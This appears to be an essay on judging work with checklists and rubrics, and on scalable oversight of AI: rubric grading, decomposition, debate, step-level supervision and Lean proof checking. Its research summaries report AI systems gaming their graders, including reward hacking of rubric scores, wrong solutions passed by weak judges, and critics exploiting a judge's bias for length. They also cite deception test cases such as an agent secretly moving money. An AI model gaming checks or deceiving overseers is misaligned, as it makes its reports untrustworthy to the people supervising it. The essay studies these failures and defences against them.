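Skill in one task also doesn't guarantee skill in another. An auditor may be expert at checking unpaid invoices but poor at noticing signs of fraud. A firm that splits an audit into pieces and gives them all to one person can't assume she is equally good at each.

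Formulas need conditions of their own. Kahneman and Klein list five:

- People have to be confident that the formula includes the right factors.
- There has to be a reliable, measurable outcome.
- There has to be a body of similar cases.
- The benefit has to justify the cost of developing it.
- Circumstances must be unlikely to change so much that the formula stops working.

Even a good formula needs someone to watch for unusual cases. Some doctors are skilled at noticing that a patient fits no familiar diagnosis and that they need to start again, which a list of known diseases can't do for them. But people who supervise an automatic system tend to become passive and less alert.

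### Scoring AI answers from a list

Developers now use lists of criteria, called rubrics, to judge AI answers that have no single correct form. A well-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, and OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, as *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes. For each conversation, physicians wrote criteria such as whether the answer tells the user to seek emergency care, and gave each a number of points. An AI model then marks every criterion as met or not met. If $s_k$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, a simple rubric score is

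$$\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Dawes recommended this kind of formula. An AI model can apply it to thousands of answers that no physician will read, and developers can see why an answer scored badly.

AI graders can be about as reliable as people at judging single criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three leading models with human experts. The models scored 79 to 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and where met and unmet criteria count equally. Human graders agree with each other about as well. But agreement on single criteria doesn't show that the total score matches what a physician would think of the whole answer.

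Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small language model to get high rubric scores, using a strong AI grader and thousands of medical questions, each with its own rubric. They then asked three leading models to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it.

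After training, the model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. The judges rated their overall quality about one point lower on a seven-point scale.

The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to what an answer should contain and less than 9% to qualities such as being correct or leaving out harmful material. It is easy to list the facts a good answer should mention, but hard to list every way an answer could mislead someone. During training, the share of content criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added roughly 13 points out of 100 to its score. The share of other criteria it met fell by two percentage points, which lowered its score by about 0.2 points. Even if it had failed all of them, it would have lost only about 4 points, and its score would still have risen. The volunteers who judged film reviews in pieces had a similar weakness,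 as they checked the quotations in front of them but often failed to notice what was missing.

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the model with a cheaper, weaker grader, it also learned to produce answers that the grader passed by mistake. On medical questions, the three stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that this grader newly credited the model with meeting early in training, and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders sometimes passed a criterion with two requirements when an answer met only one, assumed that an answer contained something it only hinted at, or accepted text that was merely on the right topic.

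Other researchers have since found similar damage. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a medical model improved on the criteria used in training but got worse on separate criteria supplied by physicians. After training, it answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' two criteria for that question. A parent needs to know what to do first, but a checklist that rewards each additional fact doesn't reward putting that advice at the top.

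A single total score can hide such losses. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) split rubric scores by aspect of quality and found that some aspects got systematically worse while the total rose. To prevent this, they compare answers on each aspect separately, so that a model can't make up for poor work on one with points on another. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random at each training step, which makes it harder for the model to learn the quirks of a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training starts.

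These results don't contradict Meehl's, because nobody had trained the patients in his studies to give whatever test answers produced a good forecast. Training an AI model on a rubric does something like that. It favours any answer that raises the score, even where a high score no longer indicates good quality, so it breaks Kahneman and Klein's condition that circumstances stay much the same. A rubric may therefore be a poor way to train models, even if it is a fair way to compare models that haven't trained on it.

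HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues kept out of training, partly supports this. With the weak grader, the model's HealthBench score rose at first and then lost a quarter of its gain, so the separate list revealed that something was wrong. But with the strong grader, the score rose until the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the original model. HealthBench also puts most of its weight on what an answer should contain, and a separate list doesn't help much if it has the same gaps.

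### Judgements that no outcome can settle

Checklists work well when experts can name most of what matters beforehand, somebody can judge each item without the rest, and the scoring rule accounts for any combination of items that changes the verdict. Predicting which borrowers will repay a loan meets these conditions well, and lenders have largely replaced loan officers with formulas. Checklists do worse when one serious fault outweighs many good features, or when the quality of the work depends on how its parts fit together. In those cases a checklist can still remind an expert what to look at, but adding up the ticks is a bad way to reach a verdict.

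By counting loan defaults, researchers have found that formulas predict them better than people do. When there is no outcome to check against, researchers have to compare one opinion with another. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* includes a study in which 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure and success was measured against a single physician's judgement. Such a study can show how well people and formulas agree with that physician, but not whether the physician was right.

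The research on rubrics has the same limitation. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges without a rubric were AI models, and no patient received the advice. The judges may well have been right that the long answers were worse, and their separate ratings of accuracy and relevance support that judgment. But they could have disliked long answers that some patients would have found useful. Comparing the answers with physicians' overall verdicts would help, though physicians can share a mistaken preference too. Settling the question would require finding out what people did with the advice and how they fared.

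For many important judgements, people learn the outcome too late or never. Those who decide whether a research programme is promising, or whether a new technology is safe enough to release, may wait years to find out if they were right, and often can't tell what would have happened otherwise. Their intuition then fails Kahneman and Klein's test, because they have had little clear feedback to learn from. But formulas can't be tested on past cases either, so their success with loans and diagnoses is weak evidence that they will work here. A committee can still write a checklist for such a judgement and measure how consistently its members apply it, but they may all reach the same wrong answer.

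## Experiments with AI systems and their human checkers

Ought's volunteers took 281 ten-minute turns at their puzzles, whereas AI systems can take millions, and every copy of a model can follow the same instructions. Researchers can also set tasks whose answers they already know, then measure what goes wrong when AI systems do the work in pieces and how many mistakes human checkers catch.

### Summaries of summaries

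An early test used summaries of whole books, which would normally take a person many hours to judge. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise short passages, then to summarise groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. At each level, people wrote example summaries and chose the better of two. They judged the summary of a passage by reading only that passage, and a higher summary by comparing it with the summaries below it, so nobody had to read the book.

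People read 40 popular books published in 2020 and graded the final summaries on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, which was roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% got a 5. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events, without explaining how the events fitted together.

Splitting the work makes this kind of failure likely. When a model summarises chapter two of a detective novel, nothing in that chapter shows that an unlocked window will identify the murderer in chapter 30. If the summary leaves the window out, the later steps can't put it back, because they work only from summaries. A person checking that summary would probably approve it, since the window doesn't seem important in chapter two. Wu and colleagues gave the model summaries of earlier passages, which help it keep track of who the characters are but don't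 show what will matter later.

Current models can read a whole book at once, so they no longer need to split it into pieces to summarize it, but a person still needs those pieces to check the summary without reading the book.

### A million steps without an error

In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues at Cognizant AI Lab used a much finer split in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They chose the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $D$ disks this takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Earlier in 2025, other researchers had found that leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but almost never with more.

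The Cognizant system, called MAKER, asks a model for one move at a time. Each request contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the position that results, and the system passes these on to a fresh copy. The system asks for each move several times, until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability $p$ and all wrong replies are the same, the right answer wins the vote with probability

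$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Suppose one reply in 1,000 is wrong. Without voting, the system would have practically no chance of completing a million moves without a mistake. With a lead of two votes, it would have a chance of about 35%, and with a lead of three, about 99.9%. Longer tasks need only slightly larger leads, because the necessary lead $k$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

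The researchers used a lead of three votes and GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, and the system made every move correctly. It also discarded replies that were too long or in the wrong format, because rambling is often a sign of faulty reasoning. Mistakes weren't fully independent. On some moves, the first two replies were both wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding the long or badly formatted replies made these double mistakes less common.

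The Towers of Hanoi is about the easiest case for splitting work. The researchers put the strategy in every request, so the model never had to work out what to do. It needed only the position of the disks and the previous move to choose the next one. Each step has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by looking for identical replies. Meyerson and colleagues call this execution, as opposed to insight, and say they deliberately tested only execution. Most expert work has no such rule for each step. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, the researchers had AI agents choose how to split the work and got promising results, but multiplication also has known rules.

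Voting also lowers accuracy when a model is more likely to be wrong than right. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes reduces the chance of a right answer to about 23%. The method therefore works only when the model usually gets each individual step right. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into such steps, or would take too much computation to split.

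### Teams that don't test the whole

MAKER's copies never had to consider whether the puzzle was worth solving or whether the result might hurt anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents work in which these questions mattered. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but they couldn't do both. In the test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the first goal, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

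The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model. One copy, the manager, split a program for detecting sepsis into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results on one task are therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will do on another.

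Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient records, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to fix it. Agents often treated the problem as outside their part of the job. When the researchers compared runs in which agents had behaved similarly in these three respects, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 percentage points to four and was no longer statistically significant.

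Reviewing each part separately didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. They tried giving each coder a reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system, and one coder was responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change any part of it.

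All five models were versions of Claude, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also read the transcripts to decide who had tested what. The explanation is weaker for the news task, where differences in testing and fixing consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model. Since no program could meet both goals, the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. A company might prefer a different balance between the goals, but it would probably want to know that its team had never tried the program on a patient.

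Other models have shown a similar weakness when they check each other. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a model had to look for misconduct in its teammates' logs. With 16 teammates, Google's Argon wrongly reported that all was well in 6% of runs. OpenAI's Astra and Sol checked all 16 logs every time, so the problem isn't inevitable.

### Marking every step of an argument

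People can also check an AI system's reasoning one step at a time. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared two ways to train a model on school mathematics. One rewarded it for correct final answers, and the other used people's judgements of each step. Both led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, and to keep this rare the researchers needed either people's judgements of the steps or a second model that had learned to imitate those judgements. Their best methods reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

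OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 human judgements of single steps and used them to train a model that scores solutions. When choosing from many attempts at each problem, this model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a scoring model trained only on final answers. Unlike final answers, judgements of steps show where a solution went wrong.

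Scoring each step works well in mathematics because a reader can usually tell whether one line follows from those above it. This check isn't fully local, since the reader can see the earlier lines. Few other kinds of reasoning divide so neatly into steps. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its R1 model and listed step scoring among its unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was right, and models learned to exploit the scoring model's mistakes.

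Later training has relied heavily on final answers, which a program can easily check in mathematics and coding. A 2026 Google DeepMind study of mathematics training, for example, had its AI judge grade the final answer, not the reasoning. Human marking of steps therefore remains a proven method for school and competition mathematics, but it hasn't become a general way to supervise AI systems. MAKER checks every step as it runs, but by voting, without human judgement.

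Checking a model's steps is also of little use if the model didn't use them to reach its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested this by inserting mistakes into a model's written reasoning. The final answer changed only 9.6% of the time, so the model was often ignoring what it had written. They then had the model split each question into subquestions and answer each one separately, without seeing the original question. With this method, inserted mistakes changed the answer 33.6% of the time. Misleading hints in the question, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

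But without misleading hints, the model was less accurate when it answered in pieces (81.8% of questions right) than when it reasoned in one go (86.0%). Hiding the rest of the question removes irrelevant hints, but also information the model could have used. These results come from a 2023 model, and the size of the trade-off may be different now.

### Specialists who can only say no

No specialist can judge a question that spans many fields, but each may be able to rule out the answers in her own field. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) showed how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from specialists' judgments that particular answers are wrong.

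Suppose each question has $K$ possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the right answer is in her field. If she says yes, they know the right answer. If she says no, they know the answer in her field is wrong, and they check whether the AI system chose it.

A system that is right never chooses the answer that the specialist ruled out. One that is wrong has chosen one of $K-1$ wrong answers, and since the researchers picked the specialist at random, there is a 1 in $K-1$ chance that she ruled out that one. If $A$ is the system's accuracy and $q$ is the share of questions on which it avoided the excluded answer, then

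$$q = 1 - \frac{1-A}{K-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A = (K-1)\,q - (K-2)$$

For example, a system that avoids the excluded answer on 90% of four-choice questions has an estimated accuracy of $3 \times 0.9 - 2$, or 70%.

A "no" contains less information than the right answer, so the researchers need $1 + (K-2)/A$ times as many questions to get an equally precise estimate from "no" answers alone. That is about four times as many for a system that is 70% accurate on four-choice questions, and 71 times as many for one that is 20% accurate with 16 choices. Using "no" answers also magnifies the effect of specialists' mistakes. With 16 choices, if $q$ is off by one percentage point, the estimated accuracy is off by 15 points.

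The experiments matched this pattern. On summaries of medical research, the estimate from "no" answers was 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from right answers. On a small set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the two estimates were 10.8% and 19.4%, and the first had a typical error of about 16 points. Combining both kinds of answer usually gave the most stable estimate. Yin and colleagues also used such estimates to guide a program that designs AI agents, and its agents did better than hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions.

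However, no specialists took part. The researchers generated the answers from answer keys, so every "no" was correct. Real specialists sometimes make mistakes, disagree about where their fields end, or face an illness that involves both the heart and the kidneys. Yin and colleagues name mistaken answers and overlapping fields as problems and suggest handling them with existing methods for unreliable labels.

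The method avoids the problem of splitting the question, because each specialist sees all of it and judges only one possible answer. But it measures how often a system is right over many questions, so a hospital could use it to decide which system to buy. A doctor couldn't use it to check a particular diagnosis unless she happened to ask the right specialist.

### When a question disappears in the split

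People who are less accurate than an AI system could still help to check it if they make different mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 people recruited online and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on the same questions about science, facts, long texts and whether an AI system was being deceptive. On the 952 test questions, the people's majority answer was correct 49.9% of the time and the model's answer 68.9%.

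The researchers then used the people's answer when the model was unsure. This raised accuracy to 69.3%, a gain of about four questions out of 952, but the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the correct answer when either had it could have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence didn't show which questions to give to people.

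Xu and colleagues also tried two ways of helping people with the questions the model was least sure about. The first showed them the model's two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but mostly because they accepted correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, 61% of them still adopted its suggestion.

The second was to split the questions. The model divided each question into about nine subtasks, answered those it was confident about and passed the others to people, which was about one in five. Then it combined the answers. On the 122 test questions in this part of the study, the numbers of correct answers were:

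| Task | Questions | People alone | Model alone | Split between both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding facts online | 20 | 9 | 6 | 11 |
| Reading long stories | 16 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Logic and other reasoning puzzles | 46 | 13 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Very hard specialist questions | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Spotting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 36 |

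Splitting helped a little where the pieces were independent. For example, to find a politician who took up a post in the year that two other events happened, people can look up each event separately. The result for long stories isn't evidence about people, because the model answered nearly all of those subtasks itself and did no better than it did alone. For some logic puzzles, the model carefully translated every statement into formal logic but didn't make solving the puzzle one of the subtasks.

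Splitting the work into subtasks failed completely on deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor giving gardening advice tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and was confident about all of them, so it passed none to people. Neither list included the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. People who read the whole conversation got nine of the 17 deception cases right.

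Seventeen questions is a small sample, and better instructions might fix much of this. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to check, for each part of a conversation, whether the assistant's behaviour matches its stated goal. That would help if the deception is visible in one part, but someone would have to know beforehand to look for deception. The participants were also laypeople, and experts might have done much better on the science questions.

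How well people check work depends on what they are shown, as well as on how the work is split. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about wildlife research. The researchers had deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. Some people had the full article, others had the three most relevant paragraphs, and others had an AI-written explanation. Those with three paragraphs were faster than those with the article and about as accurate. Those with explanations were also fast, but they accepted more of the wrong answers.

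The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. They also found that the full article may still be best for more complex answers. Three paragraphs are usually enough to check where a study took place, but they were less likely to be enough in Ought's experiment with film reviews, where judges who saw only quotations missed context spread across the whole text.

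### Judges who read the whole debate

In a debate, an opponent is meant to point out what the judge has missed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each defended one of the statements, taking three turns each of up to 100 words, and the person chose again.

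In the basic version of the experiment, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. People in another group questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements whether or not it was true. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

The rise of 16 points makes debate look more effective than it was. The researchers had chosen people so that about half began with a false belief about the subject, and the debate group happened to start below 50%, the score expected from random guessing. It finished less than eight points above 50%, and the percentages imply that it had about 92 people, too few to rule out luck. The groups also started at different levels, and their final scores differed by only about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

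Combining several people's verdicts in a vote that gave more weight to confident judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Individual judges who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but only about 28% of verdicts were that confident. Debate helped people somewhat, but even the best groups were wrong about a third of the time, which is far too often for a final check or for an argument tree in which one wrong verdict can overturn the conclusion.

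These judges also read the whole debate, which was at most about 600 words long. Nobody split the claims into subclaims or asked a judge to rule on one small piece of a huge argument. The experiment therefore tests whether people can learn from hearing both sides, which debate needs, but not whether checks of individual pieces add up to a correct verdict.

Weaker AI models mostly gained nothing as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, and three other commercial models hardly changed or improved too little to rule out chance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers first instructed models to hold either true or false beliefs, GPT-4o improved by seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by ten, so the result depends on the model and on the beliefs it starts with.

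In panels made up of copies of one model, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while in panels of different models they gave in more often when they were wrong. Copies of a model aren't independent checkers, and letting them talk to each other can spread a mistake.

### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming or logic problems, another criticise the solution, and a weaker model judge whether the solution was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five combinations of models. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two combinations, judges tended to treat the criticism as one more opinion to summarise.

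Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, though they might matter in training or on problems with longer solutions. The researchers tested only five combinations, so they treat their rule about when critics help as a hypothesis.

Training can make a judge's weaknesses much more harmful, because a model learns whatever the judge rewards. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model soon learned to write wrong ones that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge kept about the same reliability for much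 longer.

The critic raised the model's peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when a program checked the answers. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, because on a task without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

In early runs, the critics also learned to fool the judge by writing longer and longer criticisms. They won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right, because the judge preferred length. The researchers had to limit criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, debate training will probably teach critics to exploit the judge in this way by default. A critic can point out a wrong line of algebra in 150 words, but it may not be able to explain why a conclusion doesn't follow from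 twenty pages of evidence.

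## Mathematical proof, where the pieces can be checked by machine

A long mathematical argument proves its conclusion only if every line follows from earlier ones, and a computer can check that. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) quotes the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of proof from about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ that ends with the theorem. Each statement $A_i$ is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, $A_j$ and $A_j \Rightarrow A_i$.

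A machine-checkable proof splits almost perfectly into its lines. To check a line, a checker needs to see only that line and the two earlier ones it depends on. If every line passes, the rules of logic guarantee that the theorem follows from the axioms, so nobody has to decide how much each line counts. But every line has to be right, so spot checks are of little use.

A proof assistant checks every line of a proof with a small program, the kernel, which accepts or rejects each step regardless of how people or AI systems found it. An obfuscated argument can't pass this check, because nobody has to guess where its flaw is.

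People rarely write proofs all the way down to the axioms. They cite theorems from a shared library, and to use a theorem they need to know what it states but not its proof. Mathlib, the library for the proof assistant Lean, has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, as the mathematician Thomas Hales reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026).

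This also lets teams divide up a proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a project on the prime number theorem, which is about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The organisers used a "blueprint", a map of every statement and what it depends on, and software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend each picked a goal from it. These volunteers could tell that the work they inherited was sound because the kernel had accepted it, whereas Ought's relay programmers often couldn't tell. But the volunteers also relied on someone who understood the whole proof to draw up the blueprint.

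### The Kepler conjecture

Hales turned to proof assistants after a long and frustrating review of his own work. In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal-sized balls is denser than the familiar pyramid of cannonballs, which fills about 74% of space. Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. It relied heavily on computer calculations, and the journal assigned twelve referees to it.

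Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that the review of his proof went on for years until the referees quit from exhaustion. Because some doubts remained, the full proof didn't appear until nearly eight years after he submitted it. The editors then announced that they might not check the computer part of computer-assisted proofs line by line.

While he waited, Hales started a project to check the whole proof with proof assistants. Groups in Munich, Hanoi and Pittsburgh finished it in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. The definitions and the statements of the lemmas served as a specification, so anyone could prove a lemma by any method and the result would fit with the rest. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, although one set of inequalities takes about 5,000 hours of processor time.

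Checking the pieces of the proof was mechanical, but finding good pieces took years of further mathematics by someone who understood the whole proof. The argument depends on cutting space into cells, and when Hales described his original cells more precisely, the text grew to nearly 600 pages. In 2007 Christian Marchal proposed a different way to cut up space. Hales rebuilt the proof around it and broke it into largely independent sections. Every week he asked himself whether it would help more to improve the proof or to formalise it, and until shortly before the end his answer was to improve it.

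### From 20 work-years to 11 days

In 2026 AI systems began to do this translation themselves. According to Hales, Anthropic's system wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean. On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof was in Lean by the next day. OpenAI announced the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which describes such manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

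A month later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed. It says that apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero of the function has real part 1/2. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, 2026).

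Volunteers confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did it. They followed four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.
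2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 modules and no errors.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Somewhere in 17 million lines, a changed definition could make the theorem trivial. The volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and used only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement.
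4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's own kernel and several others, written by different people in different programming languages, all accepted it. They read an exported copy that couldn't run any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

The last question became more pressing in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, including Lean's kernel. Some people wondered whether an AI system might exploit a bug when it was supposed to be proving a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has never seen a system try this without being asked. He still built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. It checked the nearly 1.5 million declarations of the Riemann proof in just over three minutes.

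On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it went online, several people had found and reported problems in it with help from AI models. Alpöge's proof, though unreadable and much longer, had a firm verdict within a day, while months of expert reading hadn't settled whether Masullo's was correct.

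### A statement that compiles and means something else

In Eigner and colleagues' terms, a good proof checker gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, here a formal theorem, but it can't determine whether the theorem expresses the author's claim.

Buzzard gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no two positive cubes add up to another cube, and likewise for all higher powers. Someone might write it in Lean like this:

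$$\forall\, a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}: \quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \neq c^n$$

Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Anyone who tried to prove it would fail and would probably find out why.

Now suppose someone repairs it by requiring $a$, $b$ and $c$ to be positive, but accidentally types $n = 3$ instead of $n \ge 3$. This statement is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it, but it covers only cubes, a case Leonhard Euler worked on in the eighteenth century. A mistake that weakens a statement can pass every automatic check, whereas one that makes it false will usually be noticed when nobody can prove the statement.

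Definitions can hide mistakes too. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) discusses an example that amounts to defining $k$ as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers. There is no such number, because every $n$ equals $n + 0$. But Lean's operation for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so Lean takes $k$ to be 0 and accepts a theorem about $1/(k+1)$.

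They also prove that no program can detect every case like this, because whether a definition describes anything may depend on whether certain equations have whole-number solutions, which no algorithm can always decide. This is a worst-case result, and few definitions in ordinary papers pose this difficulty. It doesn't show how often AI systems mistranslate mathematics.

Some actual cases give a better idea:

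- **Navier–Stokes.** In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up. At one step, the paper bounds a quantity using $m + 4$ derivatives, while the Lean version needs $m + 5$, which is a weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues found another step where both the bound and the argument for it differ.
- **The October release.** OpenAI published Lean code for about 290 of its results. For around 38 of these, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem, as Buzzard reports on Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, and its Lean code proves a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.
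- **Exotic spheres.** In December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. One counterexample is enough for that, and Lean accepted one. But the accompanying papers also claim that there are infinitely many, which is more than the accepted theorem states, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).
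- **Textbooks.** Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. It reported having formalised 56% of the target statements in one of them. A reader who went through that book couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for accuracy.

The textbook case is more serious than the Navier–Stokes case, because the statements themselves were wrong. In the Navier–Stokes case, the Lean proof still establishes the main theorem. Bastounis and colleagues show only that Lean didn't check the argument in the paper, and they don't say that the paper is wrong.

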